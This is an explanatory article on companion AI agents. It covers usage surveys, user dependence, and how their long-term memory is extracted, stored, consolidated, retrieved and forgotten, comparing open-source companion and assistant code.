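# Companion AI agents: visible and hidden memory, and the risk of one-sided dependence

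## What a companion agent is, and what memory adds to it

A companion agent is an AI agent whose main purpose is an ongoing relationship with its user. The user may treat it as a friend, romantic partner, confidant or character in a long-running story, and comes back to it over weeks or years. An assistant is an AI agent meant mainly to carry out the user's tasks, such as finding information or writing code. "Agent" here means a program that combines a language model (the kind of AI system that produces the text in ChatGPT) with memory, planning and tools to work through several steps towards a goal.

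Companion agents and assistants run on much the same technology. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code of open-source companions and assistants and found shared mechanisms for memory, timers and unprompted messages. They sorted the projects by stated purpose because little else would have reliably distinguished them. Either the maker or the user can set that purpose, so one product can easily be both a companion and an assistant.

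Microsoft designed XiaoIce, a chatbot it released in China in 2014, as a companion. XiaoIce also does small jobs during a chat. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) describes a range of these skills and gives an example in which XiaoIce, while discussing the weather, adds that there is no need for moisturiser.

In the second case, by contrast, a user turned a general-purpose assistant into a companion agent. One of the ten women whom Feng and colleagues interviewed uses Anthropic's model Claude. She first came to it, in her words, "to satisfy my own desires", and only later began to regard it as her partner. She then built what she calls a desire system, a file for wishes that the agent may have no means of fulfilling. A companion agent can still handle practical tasks. Another woman in the same study has a companion that orders her takeaway meals and asks her to confirm at the end.

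### How many people use AI for companionship

Published figures run from 4% to 72%, and most of the spread comes from who answered and what the survey counted.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February. About half use chatbots, and one in ten adults uses them for emotional support. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a chart from the same survey, shows that 4% use them for companionship. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support at twice the overall rate, according to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

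*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much higher American figure, counting 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". This includes anyone who used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these is to amuse or entertain oneself, which 66% of the group had done. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey, screened 4,031 adults to reach 1,000 who qualified. Of those, 20% had used AI for company when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of adult internet users. These shares are close to Pew's figure, so the two surveys differ more in how they define companion use than in the behaviour they found.

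Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults in Britain, a sample chosen to match the census, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The question is again broad, so the weekly figure is probably the better guide to how many people have anything like a relationship with an AI.

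Young people report more use of AI companions. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. In a survey of 13- to 17-year-olds by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and media, 72% had ever interacted with an AI companion. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary for school boards, gives 13% for daily use.

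Most of this happens on general-purpose products. In the British sample, 68% used systems such as ChatGPT and 5% used AI made for companionship. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a service for talking to characters. So how ordinary chatbots handle memory matters for companionship at least as much as the design of the dedicated apps.

### From relational agents to agents on a timer

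In 2005, Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard gave the name "relational agents" to computer systems designed to form lasting social and emotional bonds with their users. One such agent was Laura, an animated exercise adviser. Their month-long study showed that deliberate relationship-building can affect how much people like and trust an agent and whether they want to keep using it (recounted in Guo, He and Quan, *Before Bringing It Up*, 2026).

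Memory was part of the concept from the start. A relationship spans many interactions, so an agent needs some record of the earlier ones, and Bickmore's *Relational Agents* makes that a design requirement. *Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (Bickmore, 2008) lists persistent memory and a way of identifying the user among the possible components. The relationship was meant to serve another goal, which was largely medical. Patients who have a good working alliance with a clinician are more satisfied and follow advice better, and Bickmore hoped that software could produce some of the same effect.

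With XiaoIce, the relationship itself became the product. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and Gao, 2018) describes how its builders optimised it for long-term engagement, measured as the expected number of conversation turns per session. They modelled chat as a Markov decision process, a mathematical framework for choosing each action by its likely later rewards as well as its immediate ones. XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session and had reached more than 660 million users by 2018. Users told Microsoft that the chats gave them a more positive outlook and a sense of belonging. But XiaoIce's builders measured success by how much people talked to it, whereas an exercise adviser succeeds when the patient walks more.

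Replika, which the company Luka released in November 2017, brought the idea to Western app stores. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, traces it to a chatbot she made from the text messages of a friend who had died. The free version offers a friend, and paying users can have a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Replika passed 40 million users in 2025.

Today's companion agents can also act while the user is away. Many have tools such as web search or email, and a heartbeat, which is a timer that wakes the agent when the user has sent nothing. One woman whom Feng and colleagues interviewed had mentioned in passing a school that she regretted not attending. At a later scheduled wake-up, her agent searched the school's website without being asked, and she was "really moved" when she saw this. She had set up the timer herself and knew how it worked, but she did not think it explained why the agent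 chose the school. Without a stored record of her remark, the agent would have had nothing personal to search for.

### One-sided dependence

One-sided dependence is a user's reliance on an agent that does not depend on the user and whose terms a company controls. Comparing it with three more familiar kinds of attachment helps clarify the definition.

People who rely on an ordinary tool rely on its function. A driver who cannot find the way without satellite navigation is dependent in a sense, but any other navigation app will do. One respondent in the Elon survey felt this way about chatbots and would switch to a better one "with zero emotional response". Another called AI "my only real buddy that won't betray me". A chatbot with the same abilities may not be an adequate replacement for someone like that, because they would lose a particular partner and a shared history. When asked how they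 would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of the Elon group said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all.

Parasocial attachment is the bond a fan feels with a celebrity who does not know the fan exists. Kirk and colleagues apply the term to relationships with AI, and it fits in one respect, since the feeling runs in one direction. But unlike a celebrity, a companion agent can reply to the user at any hour, keep a record of the user's moods, and draw on that record in its next message.

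Two people can depend on each other very unequally, but each has needs that the other may meet, and each can be hurt or leave. One Elon respondent, who granted that talking to AI is something like friendship, described the difference: "AI doesn't get self-worth from how I feel about it." Unlike a friendship, a relationship with a companion also involves a company that can change what the companion remembers about the user or raise the price of access. The company needs customers, but it depends very little on any one of them.

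People who build their own companions escape only part of this. They may own the memory files, but if a company owns the model, the company can still change or withdraw it. Someone who ran both the model and the memory on a home computer would fall outside the definition, however attached they became.

Dependence in this sense need not be harmful. A respondent whose health keeps them isolated relies on AI for social needs, and may well be better off for it. Dependence also differs from enjoyment. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again, and Kirk and colleagues treat a gap between the two as one way dependence can form. Their main marker of attachment is separation distress, which they measured as sadness when the conversations ended.

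### Why memory has to come from the product

A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Training sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that turn input text into a reply, and an ordinary chat doesn't change them. Anything specific to a user therefore has to be in the prompt, the text the model receives for each reply. During a conversation, the product keeps the earlier turns in the prompt, so a reply can refer to something from ten minutes ago, but a new conversation starts without them.

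Long-term memory fills that gap from outside the model. It is information about a user that a product stores and reuses beyond a single conversation. The software saves the conversation, or notes on it. When the user returns, it selects some of what it saved and adds it to the prompt, usually without showing the user. Products differ a good deal in how they store and select this information. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that her mother has an operation on Thursday, then types only "hi" on Friday. If the software has added a line about the operation to the prompt, the companion can ask how it went. Without that line, the same model will produce a generic greeting.

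The experiment by Kirk and colleagues shows that a companion's memory can be switched on or off without retraining its model. All participants talked to versions of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers suspected that restricting access to earlier chats might weaken attachment, so they randomly assigned whether each participant's version could access that person's earlier chats.

Visible memory is stored information that the user can open and read in the product. For example, some people Feng and colleagues interviewed add their own memory files to an official chat app and can look up what is in them. Hidden memory, which some papers call internal memory, is stored information that can shape replies but that the user cannot open. The companion app Miru is a likely example. Its notes on the relationship include the user's reactions to its earlier unprompted messages, so a rebuff may affect how the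 agent behaves later. Feng and colleagues read the app's code but did not run it, and they found nothing in the code that shows these notes to the user.

Inferred memory is what the system concluded about the user, rather than what the user said. The term describes where a record came from, so inferred memory can be visible or hidden. Suppose a user writes that she has cancelled on a friend twice this month. The software could store her statement, "cancelled on a friend twice", or an inference, "withdraws from people under stress", which may be wrong and which she never confirmed. Hidden inferences are more troublesome than visible ones because the user, the one person who could spot a mistake, can't see them.

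Users differ on whether they want a companion to show what it remembers. Guo and colleagues interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. One admired a role-play character that put the user's hand in his pocket, as in an earlier scene, without saying that he remembered it. Others wanted to inspect, correct and delete what the system retained, and one wanted it to ask before each use. The same person can have both kinds of wishes, though they call for different designs. A relationship can feel natural when the companion uses memories without mentioning them, but users cannot judge or correct memories they cannot see.

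## How a companion writes, keeps and recalls memories

Before a remark shapes a reply weeks later, software extracts information from the conversation, stores it, consolidates it with older records, retrieves it when it seems relevant, and places it in the model's prompt. The software may also forget it at some point. Many of these methods go back to three research designs from 2023: a simulated village, a companion chatbot, and an attempt to manage a language model's memory the way an operating system manages a computer's.

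### Extraction

The companion's software reads the latest stretch of conversation and writes a short note, or nothing at all. *Three Memory Architectures for AI Companions*, an account by Emotion Machine, a company that builds them, describes one way of choosing what to keep. In the company's first version, a small language model rated each piece of information from 1 to 10 for importance. Names, commitments and deadlines got 9 or 10, and chit-chat got 1 to 4. The software then rescaled the ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and stored whatever passed a cut-off of 0.55.

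The developers expected the model to underrate some remarks, so they set minimum scores for certain phrases. A remark containing "My name is" scores at least 0.85, and one containing "I never" scores at least 0.65. Whether the software saves a remark can therefore depend on its exact wording. It saves "I never got to go to that school" because the rule for "I never" applies. "I wish I'd gone to that school" matches none of the listed phrases, so the software doesn't save it if the model classes it as chit-chat.

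The opposite error is to save too much, or to save the model's guess as though the user had said it. What a project records depends partly on its purpose. Whether it saves too little or too much, the user normally sees nothing. Emotion Machine required this step to stay out of the flow of conversation, and runs it in the background so that users don't have to wait. This also means that a user can't tell from the chat whether a remark has been saved.

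### Storage

A stored memory can be a sentence, a summary or a vector, and many systems keep more than one of these. *MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion chatbot named SiliconFriend that keeps all three. It saves the dialogue with timestamps. A language model summarizes the events in each day's dialogue, then combines the daily summaries into an overall one. The model also writes daily impressions of the user's personality and merges them into a general portrait.

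The portrait is inferred memory, two steps removed from what the user typed. If the model mistakes a bad week for a gloomy temperament, the error can pass from the daily impression into the general one, where it's harder to trace to a particular conversation. Keeping the original dialogue at least makes it possible to check the portrait.

A vector is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This lets software find a note about "my mum's operation" when the user writes "the hospital rang", although the two share no words. People can't interpret vectors, so a product that shows its memory has to show the text. Storage is the step users are most likely to see, though products vary greatly in how much of it they show.

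Newer systems mostly rearrange these materials. *ThinkFlow* (2026) describes two systems from 2025. A-Mem turns conversations into small notes with tags and keywords, while MemoryOS sorts conversations into short-, mid- and long-term stores. Emotion Machine's latest version keeps memories as ordinary files in folders, which the agent searches with commands a programmer would use.

### Consolidation, often while the user is away

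New notes soon repeat or contradict old ones. Consolidation combines both into a revised set. In Mem0, a widely known 2025 system that *ThinkFlow* also describes, a language model takes each new fact and either adds it, uses it to change an existing record, removes a record, or ignores it. If a user recorded as living in Leeds mentions a flat in Bristol, updating the record is right if she has moved there, but would destroy correct information if the flat is her sister's.

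Consolidation can also produce new conclusions. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated village of 25 characters, each with a running log of what it had observed. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model wrote "reflections", general conclusions drawn from the log, and stored them alongside the observations. A character named Klaus was asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with. Without reflections, he picked the neighbour he ran into most often. With reflections, he made a better choice and picked Maria, who shared his interest in research. In a companion, though, the same process produces conclusions about a real person, who has never seen them.

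Writing memories takes time, so some systems wait until the user has gone. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (Gupta and Hsu, 2026) describes a design for a children's toy that runs without an internet connection. To answer within about two seconds, its small model can read only about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), which leaves no room for extracting memories during a chat. After a period of silence, the software splits the finished conversation into chunks, extracts memories and a profile of the child from each, and merges the results. It then compares each new memory with similar old ones and either overwrites an old memory, merges the new one into it, or adds the new one separately. The profile includes an estimate of the child's personality on two scales, Myers-Briggs and the Big Five.

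General assistants do much the same. Feng and colleagues found that the open-source assistant Sentient waits until the user is idle to reconcile duplicate and contradictory memories. Another, OpenClaw, has an optional "dreaming" job that moves recently recalled material into a lasting file without notifying the user.

Users may not notice when consolidation fails, because the companion can still seem to remember well. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited Lita, a companion that they had run for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita was supposed to compare each new observation about a user with the existing ones and raise its confidence when they matched. But the comparison split text at spaces, and the Japanese entries had none, so two of Lita's three memory layers never accumulated anything, and the store meant to model its users discarded 73.6% of its observations.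 The colleagues still rated Lita's recall of earlier conversations at about two-thirds of the scale, probably because the third layer, which held plain facts, worked. They could list what Lita remembered about them, but the list didn't show what Lita had discarded. Nine colleagues are too few to establish how often users would miss such a fault.

### Retrieval

The store soon holds more than the software wants to put in a prompt, so it has to choose. The current message or situation goes in, and a short list of memories comes out. *Generative Agents* ranks each memory by a sum:

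$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

- **Recency** is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of hours (in the village's own time) since the software last retrieved the memory. It halves in just under six days and falls to about 0.03 after thirty.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory is created. The researchers' prompt offers brushing one's teeth as a 1 and a break-up as a 10.
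- **Relevance** is the cosine similarity between the memory's vector and the vector of the current situation, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction.
- The three **α** values are weights, all set to 1.

Before adding the three quantities, the software rescales each one so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. According to the survey *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

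Emotion Machine's first version multiplies instead:

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity}\times\text{importance}\times w\times 0.995^{h}$$

Here $w$ is a weight for the user and $h$ is the number of hours since the software last accessed the memory. The two formulas use nearly the same factors but can rank memories differently. Suppose a user asks about universities a month after mentioning a school she regrets not attending. The old remark has a relevance of 0.9, an importance of 0.3 and a recency of 0.03. A note about this morning's porridge has a recency of 1 and scores 0.1 on the other two. Adding the scores ranks the school remark first, by 1.23 to 1.20. Multiplying them (with $w$ at 1) ranks the porridge note first, by 0.010 to 0.008. A close match can make up for age when the scores are added, but often not when they are multiplied, because a single low score then reduces the whole product.

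Both formulas count time from the last retrieval rather than from the original event, so a memory that comes up once is more likely to come up again. Both also depend on the user's message resembling the memory. Emotion Machine lists this as a weakness of its first version, since an important memory may not closely resemble what the user has just typed. It also skips the search on many turns, because messages like "haha yeah" give little reason to search.

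Users don't normally see how the software ranks memories or which ones it leaves out. If a reply is generic, they can't tell whether the software never stored their earlier remark or stored it and failed to find it.

### Placing memories in the prompt

A model can read only so much text at once, a limit known as its context window. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, treated this window like a computer's fast working memory and outside storage like its disk. Their prompt has three parts:

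1. fixed instructions, which tell the model how its memory works;
2. a small notepad for key facts about the user and the agent's persona, which the model can rewrite;
3. a queue of recent messages, headed by a summary of older ones.

When the prompt reaches about 70% of the window, the software inserts a warning. The model can then save anything important from the queue to the notepad or an outside archive by writing a command that the software carries out. At 100%, the software removes a batch of messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The originals stay in outside storage, where the model can search for them and bring them back. A timer can also wake the model, an early form of the heartbeat.

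Keeping the full record made a large difference in the researchers' test, which asked for specific details from five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly when it had only a summary, and 92.5% when it could search the full record through MemGPT. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary chat, because the test asked for the kind of narrow detail that summaries lose. But companionship often depends on such details, like the name of a dog.

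MemGPT later became the Letta platform (*Model-Native Computing Architecture*, 2026), and the idea that a model should manage its own memory has spread well beyond it. Context windows have also grown, and simpler arrangements have become practical. Emotion Machine's second version keeps a short list of facts about the user and puts the whole list in every prompt, with no search. The company recommends this method for most companions, but the method doesn't work with thousands of entries. The third version adds a summary of the relationship, about 500 words long, that the agent rewrites after each working session.

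A memory in the model's prompt may still be inappropriate to use. It may concern a different person or be out of date, and even an accurate memory can come up at a bad moment. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days before. Another had asked for something iced, and in the next turn the companion reminded her not to have cold drinks.

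Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing the model to check, before using each memory, whether it still holds, whether the user has put it off limits, and whether there is any reason to raise it now. Two AI judges compared 400 pairs of replies and preferred those with the checks by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The advantage was too small to rule out chance for the GPT and Claude models. These instructions probably help some models, but no users rated the replies, so there is still no evidence that people would notice the difference.

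### Forgetting

MemoryBank's forgetting rule borrows from Hermann Ebbinghaus, the psychologist who measured how quickly people lose what they have learned:

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

$R$ is retention, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. $t$ is the time since the user mentioned the item or the companion last recalled it, and $e$ is the constant 2.718. $S$ is the memory's strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to $S$ and resets $t$ to 0, which restarts the curve and makes it less steep.

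Zhong and colleagues use $R$ to adjust how likely a memory is to be forgotten. Gupta and Hsu's toy model measures $t$ in days and deletes a memory once $R$ drops below a threshold. If that threshold were 0.1, a memory that never came up again would last 2.3 days, and one recall would keep it for another 4.6 days. It would need thirteen earlier recalls to last a month without being mentioned. The formula also has no term for importance or emotion, so the memory of a bereavement fades as fast as that of a lunch order unless the conversation returns to it. A recall also strengthens a memory whether or not the user was glad to hear it mentioned.

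Zhong and colleagues call the model exploratory and highly simplified, and neither team properly tested it. MemoryBank's main quantitative test covered ten days of simulated conversation, and Gupta and Hsu did not simulate the passing of time. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compared six ways of forgetting, over 300 simulated runs with limits on how much the agent could keep. A hybrid that combined age, importance and summarising performed best overall. Keeping everything makes searches slower and noisier and retains sensitive details for longer than necessary, while crude deletion disrupts the continuity of a conversation. This conclusion seems sensible, but it comes from simulated agents on a benchmark designed alongside the method.

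When a companion appears to have forgotten something, the record may well still exist, because forgetting doesn't erase anything in many systems. Mem0's documentation page *Memory Decay* describes a setting that ranks old memories lower in search results without changing what is stored. MemGPT keeps removed messages indefinitely. Emotion Machine considers forgetting perhaps the hardest unsolved problem in agent memory, and leaves the policy to the developers who use its tools.

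### A worked example

Suppose that the agent that looked up its user's missed school keeps its memories in Ombre Brain, an open-source add-on that gives Claude a long-term memory. The software directory page Glama's *Ombre Brain* gives its formula, which in compact form is:

$$\text{score} = w(d)\times I\times n^{0.3}\times e^{-\lambda d}\times(b + k\,a)$$

- $d$ is the number of days since the memory was last active.
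- $w(d)$ is a time weight. It is 1 for the first day and 0.9 on day 2, then falls to a floor of 0.3 at about day 7.
- $I$ is importance, from 1 to 10.
- $n$ counts how many times the memory has been active.
- $\lambda$ is the decay rate, 0.05 by default.
- $a$ is arousal, or emotional intensity.
- $b$ and $k$ are constants that set how much arousal matters.

A memory moves to an archive when its score drops below 0.3. The page gives no values for $b$ and $k$, so this example assumes $b = 1$ and $k = 0.8$, with arousal running from 0 to 1 and $n$ starting at 1.

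The user writes that she always regretted not going to that school, then asks what to cook and doesn't mention the school again. The extraction step produces the note "regrets not attending the school". Because she said it in passing, the model gives it an importance of 3. It also rates the emotional arousal, which it might put at 0.3 if it treats the remark as small talk or 0.8 if it detects the regret.

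| Days since the remark | Score with arousal 0.3 | Score with arousal 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.72 | 4.92 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 21 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 27 | 0.29 (archived) | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

On day 30 a timer wakes the agent, and it looks through its active memories for something to do. With the lower rating, the memory of the school was archived three days ago, so the agent does something else. With the higher rating, the memory is still active, and the agent searches the school's website. That recall raises $n$ to 2 and resets $d$ to 0, so the score rises to 6.06. The memory now stays active for another 36 days even if nobody mentions the school again, whereas without the recall it would have gone to the archive on day 32.

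With these settings, the memory survives to day 30 only if arousal is above about 0.62. Raising importance by one point would have had as much effect as the whole difference between the two emotional ratings. So whether the user is moved that the agent remembered depends on a model's quick guess at how much she cared, and on the timer going off in the right week. Ombre Brain also records whether a feeling was pleasant, but the decay formula uses only the feeling's strength, so a humiliation lasts as long as an equally intense joy.

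The agent can also mark a memory as resolved, which cuts its weight to 5% until a keyword brings it back. If the agent wrongly concluded that she had made her peace with the school, the memory's weight would drop at once. Ombre Brain is more open than most systems because it keeps each memory in a text file that the user can read and edit. She could also stop the decay altogether by pinning this memory, but she would have to do so before day 27.

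## How companions and assistants use the same memory differently

Ombre Brain, whose decay formula determined whether the remark about the school survived, is an add-on, and a developer could attach a similar one to an assistant. Companions and assistants differ in what developers ask the model to write down and in what they let it do with those notes while the user is away. Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in November 2026. They read the code of twelve open-source projects and interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions.

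### How the researchers compared the code

Leads from social media gave the researchers seven companion projects. For assistants they relied mainly on eight searches of GitHub, the site where most open-source developers publish their code, which returned 118 different projects. Across both routes 93 projects were eligible, and two researchers picked twelve:

- four companions: Miru, pulse, Psycheros and N.E.K.O;
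- four assistants: GAIA, Sentient, Leon and OpenClaw;
- Letta Code, whose documentation presents it for both purposes;
- three components that add memory or timed wake-ups to another agent: Ombre Brain and dylan-heartbeat, both meant for companions, and mcp-memory-service.

The researchers examined each project on five dimensions: what the agent remembers, who defines its identity, when it may contact the user, what runs while the user is away, and what it can do outside the conversation. An AI coding agent drafted the records for three projects, and two researchers checked those records against the code. The researchers wrote the remaining records themselves. They consistently distinguished behavior the code enforces from behavior only requested in a prompt.

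The researchers did not run any of the software, so their findings describe how developers set these systems up. A model may seldom write a note that its prompt calls for, for example. They also chose projects for contrast, and the final twelve include six of their seven original companion candidates. The study can therefore show that a design exists, but not how common it is. It also does not cover Replika or Character.AI, whose code outsiders cannot inspect.

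### What goes into the record

GAIA's instructions sort what the user said into lasting facts, temporary states that expire, tasks that nobody is tracking yet, and events in the user's life. They do not count the assistant's own claims as evidence about the user. If GAIA remarks that a user seems to dislike her job, and she neither confirms nor denies it, GAIA should not store the dislike, because she never expressed it.

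Miru's model is instructed to note the user's emotional triggers, her habits and how familiar she and the companion have become. It writes its impressions of her in one record and the course of the relationship in another. A guess about her job could go straight into the first record, and the model could treat it as fact in later replies.

Psycheros goes further in giving the agent a point of view. Its *Memory System & RAG* says that the model writes memories in the first person, with a full description of the agent's character in its prompt. A cheerful character and a jealous one could therefore form different memories of the same conversation. The developers intend this. Psycheros' *Philosophy & First-Person Convention* includes the principle that "the entity owns their memories, identity, and choices". On that view, a user who corrects a memory about herself is editing something that belongs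 to the agent.

Companions and assistants overlap in how they use memory. N.E.K.O, a customisable catgirl companion, has a processing mode that skips stretches of conversation in which the user said nothing, and its instructions tell the model to preserve the user's corrections. This makes it closer to GAIA than to Miru. Among the assistants, Sentient stores facts about health and relationships, and Letta Code's template for describing the user includes questions about motivations and frustrations. GAIA's ban on using its own claims is also only an instruction, which the model may fail to follow.

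Marketing is a poor guide to how companions and assistants use memory. The page for the companion *Project N.E.K.O* on Steam, an online games shop, advertises a memory "that spans all experiences". GAIA's conversational prompt also describes GAIA as remembering everything, although its software stores only a selection.

Some agents also keep records about themselves. Pulse has separate journals for the agent, the user and their relationship. If a journal entry stays unchanged for 30 days, the software prompts the model to revise it, and after 90 days the prompt emphasizes growth more. The assistant Leon also has a first-person description of itself, but it covers its habits in helping the user, such as what has worked before.

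### What the user's absence means

Suppose a user goes camping and doesn't open the app for four days. Miru's prompt describes silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. As the gap grows, Miru also adjusts the numbers that represent its own mood and its estimate of the user's mood, provided the app is running. The prompt asks for light contact that doesn't demand an answer, so Miru doesn't have to reproach her when she returns. But the model still receives an emotional explanation for her absence and no information that she was camping.

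This is in tension with the advice in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions. It recommends that an AI never express "jealousy, abandonment, neediness, or distress when users disengage". Miru's prompt doesn't ask for any of these, but interpreting a user's absence as coldness makes them more likely.

Of the four companions, Miru is the only one for which the researchers say absence has emotional meaning. Pulse gives the model the length of the user's absence so that it won't answer a message from Monday as though the conversation had only paused. The add-on dylan-heartbeat wakes the model after a set period of silence, and its built-in prompt includes no interpretation of the silence.

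The assistants mostly use the user's absence to get work done. Sentient tidies its memory once the user is idle, GAIA lets temporary facts expire, and Letta Code can schedule a later turn to finish a job. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a page of the assistant's documentation, describes a timer that normally wakes the model every 30 minutes. The default prompt tells the model to follow the user's checklist if there is one, to stay silent otherwise, and not to infer tasks from earlier chats. An agent with these settings would have had no reason to look up the school its user had once mentioned. A user who wants a friendly check-in from OpenClaw has to schedule it.

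### The agent's diary and the user's file

Pulse's heartbeat lets the model choose whether to explore, create something, contact the user, or rest. Even if the model chooses to rest, pulse saves an episode with a short note and passes it to later heartbeats. So even an uneventful afternoon becomes part of the companion's past, which it can mention when the user returns. OpenClaw also keeps an internal note when a silent wake-up produces something meaningful, but stores nothing if nothing changed.

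Psycheros has a mode called Flux, off by default, in which a model writes first-person notes about the "texture" of passing time. The add-on dylan-heartbeat can also write a diary, even when it sends the user nothing. But Feng and colleagues found no code that returns the diary to the model, so the entries probably don't affect later conversations.

During the same afternoon, Sentient might revise its facts about the user and update its overall description of her. When she returns, its replies may change without any explanation. A bad revision could affect how the software treats the user, so it is arguably more serious than pulse's diary, where the invented afternoon is about the agent. The more companion-like design therefore isn't always the riskier one.

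*Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether users care about an agent's life between conversations. The study tested Auri, a pet-like companion on a messaging app. Auri sends greetings unprompted and posts updates about its invented day. Its activities change numbers for its energy and mood, which affect its tone and what it does next. Ninety-six people aged 18 to 26 used versions of Auri for one or two weeks.

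In the two-week group of 54, participants rated a "self-driven", personality-like character as the trait that did most to make Auri seem like a single, coherent being. The other 42 compared the full system with a simpler chatbot that remembered facts but had no moods or activities. They rated the part that generated Auri's activities 3.7 out of 5 for its contribution to coherence, below Auri's adaptation to the user (4.1) and its changing emotional state (3.9). In 18 interviews, 17 people mentioned Auri's recall of earlier conversations and 10 mentioned its continuing storyline. Giving Auri a narrated life seems to help, but remembering the user probably matters more. The groups were small, and a few weeks is short for a relationship meant to last for years.

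### When the agent sends a message

An assistant's unprompted message has to be useful. Sentient uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is worth sending, given the timing, the user's priorities and its earlier suggestions. GAIA's instructions allow it to act on explicit reminders and tracked tasks, but not on an intention the user merely mentioned.

Companions can send messages that aren't tied to a task. Miru may send a light greeting after a long silence or an unanswered message, and N.E.K.O invites the user to play small games. A user can judge a reminder by whether it helped, but "Thinking of you" isn't meant to help in that way, so dismissing it can feel like rejecting someone. That feeling is likely to be stronger if the companion also talks about its own needs, as some did in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study whose participants felt responsible for their companions'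 well-being.

The systems also differ in what can stop a message. In Miru, the model proposes a message, and the program checks whether the user has been active recently before delivering it. Sentient's program holds notifications during quiet hours, and N.E.K.O's pauses contact after the user says goodbye. GAIA handles one such case only through a prompt, which tells the model to stop without notifying anyone if a background job starts by mistake. No code enforces this. With the dylan-heartbeat add-on, the model has to write a particular code word to stay silent, and the program normally sends any other text to the user's phone. If the model writes "She's probably asleep, I'll leave her be" without the code word, the program may send that sentence to the user.

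### What becomes of a refusal

Four of the systems handle a "no" in quite different ways:

| System | After the user declines | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | It waits longer before the next game invitation | A delay set in code, which runs out |
| Leon (assistant) | It makes similar suggestions less often, with longer gaps | Code, once a model has classified the reply as a refusal |
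| GAIA (assistant) | It should not repeat the offer | The model following its prompt |
| Miru (companion) | It adds the user's response to its record of the relationship | How the model interprets the record later |

Miru's behaviour is the hardest to predict. If a user ignores three greetings because she is busy at work, the model might record that she prefers fewer messages, or that she has become distant. Either note could influence its behaviour for months, whereas N.E.K.O's delay ends on schedule. Miru enforces checks on when it can send a message, but it has no equally strict rule for handling refusals.

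When a limit is written in code, the program tests a condition, such as the time of day, before sending a message, and sends nothing if the test fails, whatever the model has written. A limit in a prompt is more text for the model to take into account, along with the conversation, the persona and the stored memories. Models usually follow such instructions, and several benchmarks from 2026 give an idea of how often they don't.

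*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with eleven models, mostly small or medium-sized open models. In the simplest test, the user gave one rule at the start, such as making every reply snarky. Accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last, though the best model lost no more than 12%. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, over shorter conversations and found no such decline. Average success was about 91% at turn 3 and 90% at turn 12, with one model far below the others.

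Zhu and Yuan also asked each model to restate the rule, in a separate copy of the conversation so the reminder couldn't affect the result. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule. So if a user asks her companion whether it remembers that she doesn't want messages at work, a correct answer is weak evidence that it won't message her there.

Rules that change are even harder to track. *StateWise* (2026) found that after a user withdrew certain rules, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, went back to obeying them on 11% of later turns. Having the model write out the current rules before each reply made the problem worse, and its lists matched the actual rules only 0.3% of the time. At least with a model this small, a program has to keep the list instead of the model.

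Where a rule appears also matters. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) found that coding agents followed rules in a standing policy file better than rules the user gave in conversation. GAIA's general instruction not to repeat declined offers is a standing rule, which should help, but the model still has to connect it to the particular offer the user declined in an earlier conversation.

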